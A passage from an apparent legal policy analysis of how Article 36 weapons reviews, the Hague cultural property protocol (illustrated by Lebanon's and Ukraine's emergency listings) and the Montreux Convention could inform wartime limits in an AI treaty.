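Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which every state has accepted, is another possible source of a duty to review weapons. The ICRC argues that a state cannot "ensure respect" for humanitarian law without checking its own weapons. Buchan partly agrees, but he thinks common Article 1 requires only a check against humanitarian law before a weapon reaches the battlefield, whereas Article 36 requires review from the study stage and covers all of international law.

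Goussac and Liivoja (2026) argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that common Article 1 has an advantage that matters more for AI. Because its wording is not limited to new weapons or to the period before use, it can support a review of software that changes after soldiers have started using it. Both points are sound, and together they suggest that the United States has some duty to review military AI, though that duty would begin later in development than Article 36 would require.

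The usual figure for how many states carry out reviews is "fewer than 20". It comes from Patrick Griffiths's July 2019 article in The Strategist, *Keeping up with conflict*, and Buchan still relied on it in 2026. Even if all of those states were parties to the Protocol, they would be only about one party in nine. The figure is now more than seven years old, and it counts only states *known* to hold reviews, so the true number could be higher.

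Later evidence is consistent with this but gives no new total. Experts from eight states met in Sydney in April 2024 to compare how they review autonomous weapons. The summary of their meeting, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024), describes legal review as "far from universal". *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that government experts again described their national procedures voluntarily at a third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025.

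States share information about their reviews by choice. Other parties may ask about a state's review procedure, but each state decides who, if anyone, sees the results. Reviews tend to be secret for national security reasons, and no inspector checks them. Goussac and Liivoja argue that reviews can still build confidence, because a government can explain when it reviews systems and against what standards without revealing what it found. That might reassure an ally, but a rival deciding whether to limit its own AI programme would want much more, because it could not tell a careful review from a perfunctory one, or from none at all.

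### What AI changes

Reviewers normally rely on tests. They can fire many missiles of the same type, measure how often they miss, and expect the next one produced to behave the same way. AI systems are harder to assess. A model may distinguish soldiers from civilians very accurately in trials, but if no one can explain how, reviewers can't be sure it will do as well somewhere new. Its training data may omit conditions that occur in battle. An enemy can also cause errors deliberately, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport.

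Buchan makes technical experts responsible for convincing reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to limit the system to defensive tasks or stable environments, require direct human control throughout, or reject it.

Even a thorough review can go out of date. Suppliers increasingly deliver military AI as a service, which they update and retrain after the armed forces have begun using it. Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons to cover their whole life. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires less, because a system becomes new again only when there is a material change. He says software that defends a state's own networks would need another review if engineers modified it to attack the enemy's, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. His reading fits the word "new" better, but it works only if somebody checks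 whether each change is material.

A different problem is whether Article 36 covers AI that advises people instead of firing anything. Israel used three such systems in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. Lavender identified suspected members of armed groups, Where's Daddy? tracked them to their homes, and Gospel picked out buildings and other structures as possible targets. People made the final decisions. Buchan argues that all three are means of warfare because they supply information for targeting and so directly affect Israel's ability to attack. Software that only maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate would not qualify.

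According to Buchan, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a tool like Gospel could fall outside its reviews unless it were an integral part of a weapon. US policy may be somewhat broader in practice. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, cites a separate directive that also requires the military's purchases of information systems to comply with the law of armed conflict.

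In a 2025 article, Goussac and Liivoja favour Damian Copeland's functional approach, in which reviewers ask what a system does and whether international law regulates that function, instead of arguing over categories. This approach is better for AI because software that chooses targets can cause as much harm as the missile that hits them.

The largest gap in Article 36 concerns general-purpose models. The article binds states, so it does not cover a company that develops a product for the open market. The duty begins only when a government examines the product, for example to decide whether to buy it or license its export. Early review therefore fails for a large model trained for civilian customers, because training is over by the time a defence ministry considers it. Reviewers would also struggle to identify the model's normal or expected use, because one office might use it to summarise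 intelligence reports and another to propose targets. They would have to review each military use separately.

The company also holds most of the test data and expertise, and may withhold them to protect trade secrets or avoid liability. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) describes the consequences for Britain, where companies now start much of the development of military AI. These companies have no obligation to make products that comply with the law of armed conflict, and official guidance gives them little help. In its section on ethics and law, the Ministry of Defence's main publication on AI devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law. Sari and Evans warn that the ministry could have to choose between an expensive redesign and using a system that may not comply with the law. They want the ministry to tell companies during development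 what the law requires.

### Guidance for commanders and lessons from cyber weapons

Buchan's main proposal is to treat a review as a two-way ("dyadic") process between reviewers and commanders. Reviewers cannot determine in advance whether a particular attack will be proportionate, but they can identify what makes a system likely to break rules such as proportionality and tell commanders what to check.

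In one of Buchan's hypothetical examples, tests show that a driverless vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may deploy it. For Where's Daddy?, which directs attacks to people's homes, Buchan would have the reviewer warn of the danger to families and neighbours, require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each strike, and stress the need to consider waiting or using a smaller munition.

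This would be more useful to an officer than a certificate that the weapon is lawful. As Buchan describes it, though, most of the information goes from reviewers to commanders. With AI systems, commanders should also report back to reviewers, because the systems' mistakes may appear only in use. Lawand's guide already recommends a new review when there is new evidence about how a weapon performs, so a state could require units to report errors and set how many would trigger a new review.

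Reviewers have already dealt with fast-changing software in cyber weapons, which operators often build for a single target and modify whenever the target's defences change. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (December 2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano propose borrowing a standard from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. That standard requires a new review after "significant changes" but not after "minor changes" that do not affect what the weapon does in an operation. They accept that states may have to repeat reviews during active hostilities, and that the boundary between significant and minor is hard to draw.

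They also recommend Germany's approach to cyber tools, in which lawyers review a tool while an operation is being planned and combine the review with the precautions that commanders must take before an attack. Civilian software would need a review when armed forces acquire it for use in conflict. They want states to take extra care in predicting the effects of systems that keep learning. If a system makes targeting judgements itself, reviewers should examine whether it can apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, which they would otherwise leave mainly to the people planning the attack.

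The German approach suits a tool built for one operation. It is riskier for an AI model that thousands of drones will share, because lawyers planning one attack have little reason to consider how the model will behave elsewhere.

### A targeting model with weekly updates

Suppose a state at war uses small drones with an onboard model that recognises armoured vehicles. Its reviewers have approved the drones for open country, on condition that a human operator confirms every target. Engineers send out an update each Monday. Applying the material-change test to five possible updates gives these results:

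| Change | New review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers compress the model to save battery power | No, if tests show the same accuracy | The drone does the same job in the same way |
| Engineers retrain it to recognise tanks that the enemy has covered with tyres | Depends on the tests | The intended targets are the same, but the model may now mistake some civilian vehicles for tanks |
| Engineers add supply lorries to the list of targets | Yes | Military lorries are much easier to confuse with civilian ones |
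| Engineers remove the operator's confirmation | Yes | The drone now decides by itself to attack, which the reviewers did not approve |
| Commanders start sending the drones into towns | Yes | The software has not changed, but its expected use has |

The tyres come from a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025. McKee and Colclough, who describe it, leave open when retraining a system to cope with new enemy tactics should require a new review. National rules could well give different answers. Under US Army policy, a substantial change to a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion, but the tyre update may not substantially change either. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in a 2016 statement that Buchan quotes, promised further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability, which presumably includes gaining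 the ability to recognise disguised tanks.

Someone would therefore have to test the model every week to find out whether it needs a review. The tests should include plenty of civilian vehicles, because a model that finds more tanks may also mistake more civilian vehicles for tanks. Engineers should also compare each version with the last one that reviewers approved. If they compared it only with the previous week's version, a dozen seemingly minor updates could add up to a large change over three months without anyone noticing.

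Reviewers could save time by approving a range of updates in advance. For example, they might allow retraining on new images of armoured vehicles as long as the rate of false identifications stayed below a fixed level, and require a full review for any other update. McKee and Colclough suggest a similar approach, in which the basic system undergoes one legal review and lawyers in the theatre of war check later modifications.

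A training cap would probably miss all five changes. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's forces use models with millions of parameters, roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest hardware. Retraining a model of that size takes very little computation. Article 36 still applies, because the duty depends on a system's military role, not its size. An AI treaty that aimed to restrain battlefield systems as well as the largest models would need both a training cap and rules based on military role.

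### What war does to reviews

Article 36 contains no exception for emergencies. A belligerent that buys drones in a hurry must still determine whether it can use them lawfully. But the article sets no minimum length or list of tests for a review, so a government can shorten the process considerably without openly breaking the rule. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that most of its experts thought advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review of a cyber weapon.

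The war in Ukraine shows why governments want faster reviews. McKee and Colclough describe how each side quickly responds to the other's innovations with its own. They argue that forces may have to update AI targeting software within hours, rather than weeks or months. They focus on how this pace would affect American procedures and do not describe how Ukraine reviews its own weapons.

The National Security Law Division, a central office, conducts the US Army's reviews. They concentrate on whether a weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering and whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. If soldiers substantially modify a weapon in the field, the same office must review it again. McKee and Colclough call this arrangement a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with changes at the front.

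Proposals made in 2025 would let lawyers in combat units carry out preliminary reviews, give theatre commanders and their legal staff authority over certain categories, and create a board to fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to sort them. Lower-level officers would have more power to approve weapons during named combat operations. The proposals were not Army policy. If the Army adopted them, the review procedure would loosen in war, but the legal standard would stay the same.

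Britain's Ministry of Defence has committed to reviewing equipment even when another country's forces already use it and may have reviewed it. Israel has publicly endorsed legal reviews, and if Buchan is right about what counts as a means of warfare, those reviews should have covered Lavender, Where's Daddy? and Gospel. Governments usually keep reviews secret, so their public support for them is weak evidence of how thoroughly they examined a particular system during a war.

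The same secrecy makes it hard to measure how much war shortens reviews in general. In 2025 Goussac and Liivoja described the public record of state practice as relatively limited. They observed that governments are under pressure to buy and deploy military AI faster, and may be changing their procurement procedures in response. They want each accelerated procedure to include a fixed point for the legal review, so that officials do not skip it or hold it too late to affect the decision.

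Moving reviews closer to the fighting would save time, and the lawyers there would know how soldiers use the system. But they might also work under the commander who wants the update that week. Lawand advises states to ensure the reviewing body can act impartially, which is much easier for an office outside the chain of command. If lawyers at the front make the first decision, a central office could re-examine it within a few days and withdraw the update if they were wrong. But by then the drones might already have used the update in an attack.

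## Protection of cultural property

Monuments and museums receive the highest level of legal protection, called enhanced protection, only if an international committee puts them on a list, which it can do in peace or in war. The outbreak of fighting starts some more general duties and opens a faster route onto the list. An AI treaty could likewise set limits that begin automatically or limits that wait for a committee's decision.

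Two treaties contain most of the rules. The 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property in armed conflict covers important monuments, archaeological sites, works of art, books and archives, and the museums and libraries that hold them. It had 136 parties in December 2025 (Armenian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *UNESCO adopted a resolution*, 2025). The Second Protocol of 1999 adds stricter rules that bind only states that also join it. Britain joined in 2017. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published the full text in *Second Protocol to the Hague Convention of 1954* (2024).

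### Preparation in peacetime

Article 3 of the Convention requires states to prepare in peacetime to safeguard the cultural property on their territory by taking "such measures as they consider appropriate". A government could comply by doing very little, so Article 5 of the Protocol gives examples: inventories, plans for fire and structural collapse, arrangements for moving objects or protecting them where they are, and an authority responsible for the work. Parties must also include the rules in their military regulations and pass criminal laws against serious violations.

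The Convention gave nobody the job of checking compliance with these duties. *How the Guidelines for the Implementation of the 1999 Second Protocol* (2022) recounts that the 1954 conference discussed a supervisory body but did not create one. Under the Protocol, the parties elect a Committee of twelve states. It meets once a year, holds extraordinary sessions when necessary, and considers the reports parties must submit every four years. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, provides its secretariat.

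Work that a government puts off in peacetime is much harder once war begins. Geranpayeh reports in *Unesco grants enhanced protection to 39 Lebanese heritage sites as war escalates* (2026) that a month into the 2026 war in Lebanon, officials in the ancient port of Byblos were still preparing to move archaeological finds somewhere safer. By then, more than a million people had fled their homes, including many who would normally look after the sites.

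### General protection and military necessity

Article 4 of the 1954 Convention protects all property that meets the Convention's definition, whether or not it is on a list. This protection applies once an armed conflict begins, which is decided by much the same factual test as for the Geneva Conventions. States must not direct hostile acts at the property, or use it or its immediate surroundings in ways likely to expose it to damage. An army that puts guns in a museum's garden therefore breaks the rule even if nobody fires at them.

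Both duties have an exception for imperative military necessity. The Convention does not define the term, which leaves a belligerent much freedom to decide when the exception applies. Article 6 of the Protocol narrows the exception considerably.

Suppose enemy spotters are directing artillery fire from the bell tower of a historic church. Under the Convention alone, a commander could order the tower's destruction and cite military necessity. Under the Protocol, the commander must first establish that the tower's function has made it a military objective, and that no feasible alternative, such as hiding the troops behind smoke, would give a similar advantage. The officer who decides must normally command at least a battalion, and must warn the enemy if circumstances permit. Once the spotters leave and the tower has no other military function, the commander can no longer cite military necessity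 to attack it.

Any emergency exception to a wartime training cap should be at least as specific as the one in Article 6. If an AI treaty simply exempted military necessity, each belligerent could release itself from the cap on the first day of the war. Drafters could instead specify the facts that must exist, rule out the exception where an alternative would work, and reserve the decision for a head of government. They would still have to decide who checks that these conditions are met. Under Article 6, the commander who wants to attack makes that judgment.

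The Protocol also requires a state that occupies another party's territory to prevent illicit exports of cultural property, most archaeological digs, and alterations meant to hide or destroy historical evidence. Unlike the Geneva Conventions, the Protocol applies as a whole to a civil war on a party's territory.

### How a site gains and loses enhanced protection

Article 10 sets three conditions for enhanced protection. The property must be cultural heritage of the greatest importance for humanity. National law must recognise its exceptional value and give it the highest level of protection. The property must not be used for military purposes or to shield military sites, and the state that controls it must declare that it will never be used in these ways.

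In the ordinary procedure under Article 11, that state applies to the Committee, which informs all the other parties. They have sixty days to comment, and may comment only on whether the site meets the three conditions. A listing normally needs two-thirds of the members voting (eight if all twelve vote), but four-fifths (ten of twelve) if another party has commented. The protection starts when the Committee enters the site on the list.

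Under Article 11(9), a party to a conflict may make an emergency request for provisional enhanced protection when hostilities break out. The Committee passes the request to the parties to the conflict, considers their comments quickly and decides as soon as possible. Approval always requires a four-fifths majority, so three votes against out of twelve would block the request. The site must meet the first and third conditions, but the check on national law can wait for the regular procedure. The outbreak of war therefore gives a party only the right to apply, and the stricter duties depend on the Committee's approval.

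Members of the Committee may not vote on property affected by a conflict in which they are fighting. An AI treaty that gave a committee power over wartime limits, or over a register of protected AI uses, would need the same rule, because otherwise a state at war could vote to protect itself, as the Security Council's permanent members can.

Once a site is on the list, Article 12 restricts both the attacker and the holder. The main differences from general protection under the Protocol are as follows.

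| | General protection | Enhanced protection |
|---|---|---|
| How property gets it | Automatically, if it meets the Convention's definition | By a decision of the Committee |
| Military use by the holder | Only if no other feasible method would give a similar advantage | Never, and the same goes for its immediate surroundings |
| When the enemy may attack | Its function has made it a military objective, and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage | Its use has made it a military objective, and an attack is the only feasible way to end that use |
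| Who may order the attack | An officer commanding at least a battalion, or a smaller force if circumstances leave no choice | The highest operational level of command* |
| Warning | When circumstances permit | Always, with reasonable time for the enemy to stop the use* |

\* Unless immediate self-defence makes this impossible.

An object's location can generally help to make it a military objective, but under Article 13 a site does not lose enhanced protection because of its location. An army might want to destroy a hilltop castle because of the view from its walls, but a castle with enhanced protection keeps it unless somebody uses the castle militarily, and regains it when that use stops. The Committee can also suspend or cancel a site's enhanced protection if the site no longer meets the conditions or if people commit serious violations by using it to support military action.

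Article 15 makes individuals criminally liable for intentionally attacking a site under enhanced protection, or for using the site or its immediate surroundings to support military action, so officers on either side could face trial. A party must prosecute or extradite anyone it finds on its territory who is suspected of these offences, or of extensive destruction or appropriation of protected property, wherever the crime took place. Article 15 also covers attacks on property under general protection, and theft, pillage or vandalism, but the duty to prosecute or extradite does not extend to these. Article 16 makes a large exception for soldiers and nationals of a state outside the Protocol, who incur no criminal responsibility under it unless that state has accepted and applied its rules or they serve in the forces of a state that has joined.

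Two of the Protocol's final provisions apply specifically in wartime. A state that joins usually has to wait three months before the Protocol binds it, but under Article 44 a belligerent's ratification takes effect immediately. Under Article 45, a belligerent's withdrawal does not take effect until hostilities end or the return of cultural property is complete, whichever is later. An AI treaty would benefit from a version of Article 44, because two states that agreed to limits during a war could then bind themselves the same day.

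### Lebanon's emergency listings

Lebanon has used the emergency route twice, both times during fighting between Israel and the armed group Hezbollah. On 7 November 2024 an Israeli airstrike destroyed an Ottoman-era building near the Roman temples at Baalbek. Lebanon asked for an extraordinary session of the Committee, which met eleven days after the strike and gave provisional enhanced protection to 34 sites. The sites included Baalbek and the ancient city of Tyre, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Threatened by Israeli Airstrikes, Lebanon's Cultural Sites Get Increased Protection from UN* (2024).

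A new round of the conflict began in March 2026. About 30 people worked for two weeks on a second application. Lebanon again requested the meeting, and two-thirds of the Committee's members supported it, according to UNESCO's notice. On 1 April the Committee met in Paris and granted provisional enhanced protection to another 39 sites, along with more than $100,000 in emergency aid. Naharnet's *39 cultural properties in Lebanon placed under enhanced protection* reproduces UNESCO's announcement and the full list, which includes the National Library and the mosques and bathhouses of Tripoli.

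The committee acted fast for an international body, but the 39 sites still went without enhanced protection for roughly the first month of the war. A similar delay would matter more under an AI treaty, because the pressure to break a training cap would be greatest in the first weeks of a war. A stricter cap should therefore start automatically, and a committee could handle exceptions and disputes afterwards.

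The larger problem was that Israel, the attacking state, has joined the 1954 Convention but not the Second Protocol, as ICOMOS Lebanon (2026) points out in an alert on Beaufort Castle, one of the sites. (ICOMOS, the International Council on Monuments and Sites, is a professional body for heritage conservation.) The prohibition in Article 12 therefore did not bind Israel as a treaty rule, and Israeli soldiers could not be held criminally responsible under Article 15. Before the April meeting, L'Orient Today's *Lebanese heritage* (2026) overstated the protection by describing the status as legally binding on any party that might attack the sites.

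Although Lebanon is a party to the Protocol, under Article 3 it owes the Protocol's duties to Israel only if Israel accepts and applies them. Lebanon still has a reason to keep fighters out of listed sites, because the Committee could suspend the sites' enhanced protection.

Israel still had to follow the Convention's rules on general protection, but with their undefined exception for military necessity instead of the Protocol's narrower one. Israel has also joined the 1972 World Heritage Convention, whose members promise not to take deliberate measures that might damage world heritage in another member's territory. Customary law requires precautions against incidental damage as well.

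### Damage to the listed sites

Tyre, a Phoenician city with extensive Roman remains, had been on the list for more than a year when the 2026 fighting started. ICOMOS Lebanon's *Lebanon Alert on Tyre 2* (2026) records a strike 50 metres from the ruins in October 2024, before the listing. On 6 March 2026 an airstrike hit the entrance of Tyre's Al-Bass archaeological site. It killed at least one person and damaged the perimeter near the Roman hippodrome, according to another ICOMOS Lebanon alert. By 1 April UNESCO had confirmed damage to the city.

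ICOMOS's *Urgent Alert* (2026) reports that strikes on 7 June damaged the entrance, administration buildings and archaeological warehouses of the World Heritage site. On 9 June UNESCO announced that it had confirmed damage at Tyre, Beaufort Castle and Chama' Citadel, all of which had enhanced protection (quoted in Ditmars, *International organisations and Lebanese culture ministry issue warnings*, 2026). *Israel damaged heritage sites across south Lebanon, minister says* (Abidellaoui, Ashawi and Madi, 2026) reports that Reuters journalists at Tyre that month saw an ancient column missing its crown, and that explosions had thrown the barriers meant to shield the ruins into the middle of the site.

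Israel's military told Reuters that it strikes only out of military necessity, takes "sensitive sites" into account and has a rigorous approval process. This roughly follows the language of the 1954 Convention. Damage alone does not show that anyone broke the law, because an attack on a lawful target nearby can harm a protected site without being excessive or careless. To decide whether the strikes at Tyre were lawful, investigators would need to know what the targets were and what the commanders expected to happen.

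Israeli and Lebanese officials disagree about military use at Beaufort, a Crusader fortress on a ridge in southern Lebanon. Israeli troops captured the castle on 31 May. A week later, an Israeli spokesperson called the area "a strategic geographic asset", said Hezbollah had launched about 400 missiles from it, and described a major underground complex in the rock. Lebanon's antiquities department replied that the infrastructure shown in Israel's maps and videos was far from the castle.

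On the night of 30 July, Israel detonated about 700 tonnes of explosives beneath the ridge. Days earlier, UNESCO's World Heritage Committee had used a separate emergency procedure to add Beaufort and four other castles to both the World Heritage List and its list of sites in danger. Experts feared that the blast had damaged Beaufort but could not inspect it while Israel occupied the site (Geranpayeh, *Unesco urged to investigate after Israeli forces trigger explosions*, 2026). Israel still occupied it when UNESCO's director-general visited Lebanon in August (The National, *Lebanese officials highlight cultural sites at risk from Israeli attacks*, 2026).

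If the Protocol had bound Israel, neither missile launches from the wider area nor the castle's commanding position would have been enough to end its protection. Tunnels directly underneath might have counted as military use of the castle or its immediate surroundings. But Israeli troops held the ridge by late July, so it would have been hard to argue that Hezbollah was still using the castle and that only an attack could stop it. Israel's better argument would have been that it aimed at the tunnels, not the castle. The legal questions would then have been whether the expected damage to the castle was excessive and whether a smaller charge would have worked. ICOMOS Lebanon says Israel had reportedly used more precise methods at the same site on 13 July.

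Beaufort also shows a weakness in the holder's declaration. Lebanon's government can promise that nobody will use the site for military purposes, but it does not control Hezbollah. Governments would have a similar problem under an AI treaty if they made promises about data centres controlled by armed groups or uncooperative companies.

### Ukraine and the size of the list

Lebanon now has 73 listed sites, all from the two emergency decisions. UN News' *UNESCO grants 'enhanced protection' to cultural heritage sites in the Middle East* gives the national total as 39, but that counts only the April 2026 decision. Ukraine has 46, after the Committee added 19 in December 2025, according to The Gaze's *UNESCO grants enhanced protection status to 19 more Ukrainian heritage sites*. The additions include the Potemkin Stairs in Odesa and the medieval Akkerman Fortress.

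Ukraine's first listings came in September 2023, a year and a half after Russia's full-scale invasion. They included Derzhprom, a modernist office complex in Kharkiv, and Saint Sophia Cathedral in Kyiv. A Russian bomb hit Derzhprom in October 2024, and a blast damaged the cathedral during an attack on Kyiv in June 2025. Russia, like Israel, has not joined the Second Protocol.

These cases show that attacks can still damage listed sites, but not whether listing reduces the damage. To find that out, researchers would have to compare listed sites with similar unlisted ones at the same distance from military targets. Even then the result might mislead, because governments in a hurry are likely to list the places they think are in most danger.

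### Late listings, absent powers and weak enforcement

Lebanon and Ukraine obtained their first listings only after they came under attack, although the ordinary procedure is open in peacetime. UNESCO's *Cultural Property under Enhanced Protection* urges governments to apply early, since prevention is the best form of protection. But a government that applies early has to strengthen its national law and permanently give up military use of the site, in return for protection in a war that may never come.

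The emergency route is a partial answer because it lets a government act when the danger is obvious, but it may also encourage delay. Early listing alone may not do much to protect a site, either. Tyre, Beaufort and Chama' received enhanced protection in 2024, but attacks damaged all three during the 2026 fighting.

A more serious weakness is that three major military powers, the United States, Russia and China, have joined the 1954 Convention but not the Second Protocol. A state at war with one of them could list every monument it had, and its enemy would still not be bound by Article 12. General protection would still apply, and a state outside the Protocol can accept its rules for a particular war, but neither helps much if that state prefers the Convention's looser exception for military necessity. The problem would be worse for an AI treaty, because a training cap that left out the United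 States or China would miss many of the largest training runs.

Enforcement is weak even among parties. The Committee can comment on reports, send aid and change the list, but it has no inspectors with a right to enter a war zone and cannot punish a state. Its aid fund held just under $500,000 in March 2022. After an airstrike on Chama' Citadel in April 2026, ICOMOS Lebanon complained that protection frameworks "struggle to translate into effective safeguards on the ground".

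In Naharnet's *UN to list south Lebanon historic castles as 'in danger' from conflict* (2026), Lazare Eloundou Assomo, who directs UNESCO's World Heritage Centre, accepted that it has no peacekeepers to send but argued that it can "send a message to the entire world". He was talking about World Heritage listing, but the same defence could be made of enhanced protection. Jad Tabet, an adviser to Lebanon's culture ministry, called the April decision "a moral and symbolic move".

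Listing also brings money, training and technical help, and it can make later denials harder. UNESCO compares satellite images from before and after reported strikes, so it can sometimes confirm damage without entering the area. Courts may also be able to apply law other than the Protocol. In 2016 the International Criminal Court, applying its own statute, sentenced Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi to nine years in prison for attacks on mausoleums and a mosque in Timbuktu.

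ICOMOS Lebanon's most useful proposal is a permanent channel for armed forces to notify the World Heritage Centre before they operate near a protected site. Experts could then suggest a smaller explosive charge or a safer method while the commander could still change the plan. But this would work only if armed forces revealed operations in advance, which they would often refuse to do.

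## The Montreux Convention and the duties of neutral states

The Montreux Convention of 1936 governs the Turkish Straits, the only sea route between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. It has one set of rules for peace and stricter ones for war, so it is a close precedent for an AI limit that tightens when fighting starts. Turkey applies the wartime rules even in wars it is not fighting. It then acts as a neutral state, which takes no part in an international armed conflict and has duties towards both sides. Two treaties of 1907 set out the general duties of neutral states, and lawyers are now trying to apply them to data centres.

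### One treaty for peace and war

In peacetime, merchant ships of any flag may pass freely through the Straits, but warships face limits on number, size and length of stay. Foreign warships passing through at any one time may normally total no more than nine ships and 15,000 tons. According to Türkiye's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states outside the Black Sea may together have no more than 45,000 tons of warships in it, and any one of those states no more than 30,000. Their warships must leave within 21 days.

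The original ceiling was 30,000 tons, but the drafters let it rise to as much as 45,000 if the strongest Black Sea fleet grew. They also required the Black Sea states to report their tonnage to Turkey twice a year. A training cap would need a similar formula, because AI developers add computing power much faster than governments can renegotiate a treaty.

The Montreux Convention's rules for war depend on Turkey's position. The full text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1936 Convention Regarding the Regime of the Straits* (2019), distinguishes four situations.

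| Situation | Merchant ships | Warships |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | Free passage | Peacetime limits |
| War, with Turkey neutral (Articles 4 and 19) | Free passage | Belligerents may not pass, with a few exceptions. Peacetime limits apply to everyone else |
| Turkey considers itself in imminent danger of war (Articles 6 and 21) | Free passage, but ships must enter by day and follow Turkey's route | Turkey decides |
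| Turkey at war (Articles 5 and 20) | Free passage by day on Turkey's route, except for enemy ships and ships that help the enemy | Turkey decides |

Under Article 19, belligerents' warships "shall not" pass through the Straits while Turkey is neutral. The ban covers both sides, whoever started the war. In the Lieber Institute's *Closing the Turkish Straits in Times of War*, Raul Pedrozo of the US Naval War College writes that Turkey "may" prohibit them from passing, but the treaty makes the ban mandatory.

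Article 19 has two exceptions for helping the victim of an attack, but both depend on the League of Nations, which was dissolved in 1946. A third exception still matters. It lets a belligerent's warship return to its base if the war has separated them. This rule, which the Soviet Union wanted in 1936, greatly weakens the ban for any state with a fleet based in the Black Sea.

Article 21 gives Turkey far more freedom. If it considers itself in imminent danger of war, it can close the Straits to any warship, and can even refuse to let ships return home if they belong to the state that caused the danger. It must notify the other parties, and must reverse the measures if two-thirds of the League's Council and a majority of the signatories find them unjustified. Under the text, the measures stand unless both groups reject them, although *To Close or Not to Close* (Oral, 2022) describes a vote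 that Turkey must win to continue them. Since nobody transferred the Council's role to the United Nations, no one can now overrule Turkey by this route. An AI treaty that gave emergency powers to one state would need to name both a reviewing body and a successor to it.

### From "military operation" to "state of war"

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked Turkey to close the Straits to Russian warships. Turkey replied that it could not stop ships from returning to their bases. Turkey was then calling the invasion a "military operation", so the wartime rules did not take effect.

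Three days later the foreign minister, Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu, told CNN Turk, "It's no longer a military operation but a state of war." The Moscow Times' *Turkey Says May Block Russian Warships* (2022) also reports his warning that ships must not abuse the exception for returning vessels by declaring that they were going home and then joining the war. On 28 February Turkey announced the restrictions. It also asked all governments, including those outside the war, not to send warships through.

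That request went beyond Article 19, which lets neutral warships pass within the peacetime limits. Pedrozo argued that only Article 21 could justify a general ban, and doubted that Turkey could convincingly claim to be in danger of war when it was on good terms with both sides. A year later, Just Security's *Assessing Military Operations in the Black Sea* concluded that Turkey seemed to be using the wider powers of Article 21 without saying so.

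*Managing Montreux* (De Waal, 2026) offers a better explanation, based on interviews with Turkish officials. One official described two verbal agreements from February 2022 as "Montreux Plus". Russia agreed not to bring back warships that belonged to its Black Sea Fleet, and NATO members from outside the region agreed to stay away. If this account is right, Turkey did not need to rely on Article 21, because states may choose not to use a right of passage. But nobody has published the terms, and either side could change its mind.

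Before 2022, Turkey had applied the wartime rules only in the Second World War. It did not recognise a "time of war" in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine, or during Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, according to Just Security's *The Russia-Ukraine Conflict, the Black Sea, and the Montreux Convention*. It turned back two American hospital ships in 2008, but under the peacetime tonnage limits.

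The decision in 2014 is hard to reconcile with the text. Oral argues that Article 19 needs no declaration of war, citing common Article 2 of the Geneva Conventions to support a reading based on the facts. On that reading, Russia's use of force in Crimea should have closed the Straits to Russian and Ukrainian warships eight years earlier. Instead, Russia could legally keep strengthening its fleet. Under the convention, Turkey supervises passage, but "time of war" is not defined, so in practice the ban starts when Turkey recognises a war. A supplier state asked to cut off a belligerent under an AI treaty would have the same opportunity to delay, and perhaps stronger commercial reasons to do so.

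### Effects on the fleets

Russia lost the most from the closure. Article 19 kept out warships based outside the Black Sea, such as the cruisers *Marshal Ustinov* and *Varyag*, which were in the Mediterranean but belonged to the Northern and Pacific fleets. The verbal agreement also kept out ships that could have claimed the right to return to base in the Black Sea. Turkish officials estimate that there were up to thirty of these, and de Waal reports that Turkey refused a Russian request to send in four warships.

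The closure made Russia's losses much harder to replace. Russia could not bring in another cruiser after Ukraine sank the Black Sea Fleet's flagship, the *Moskva*, in April 2022, and it later had to move ships away from Crimea. De Waal told DW's *Why a 90-year-old treaty limits NATO in the Black Sea* (2026) that the convention and Turkey's policy were "absolutely crucial in allowing Ukraine to survive". That may be too strong, because Ukraine's missiles and sea drones did the damage, and de Waal himself suggests that Russia may have kept ships away partly because they would have become targets.

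In early February 2022, shortly before the invasion, six Russian landing ships and a submarine passed through the Turkish Straits for an exercise. Pedrozo considers their passage lawful because the peacetime rules still applied. Any limit that begins with war favors the attacker, since only the attacker knows the date and can act before it. A state planning an invasion could likewise finish a large training run the week before, so an AI treaty would have to restrict the use of models trained shortly before a war, as well as new training.

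Russia also had ways around the restrictions on the Straits. It can move smaller warships from the Caspian Sea through the Volga-Don Canal, which it controls. It has also carried military cargo on civilian ships, and RUSI's *Russia Is Violating the Montreux Convention with Civilian Ships* (2023) gives the *Sparta IV* as an example. Whether this breaks the convention depends on the ship's status. Article 4 lets merchant ships carry "any kind of cargo" even in war, but a naval auxiliary counts as a warship. The ship-tracker Yörük Işık, who regards the traffic as an open violation, told de Waal in May 2026 that it had stopped about a year earlier.

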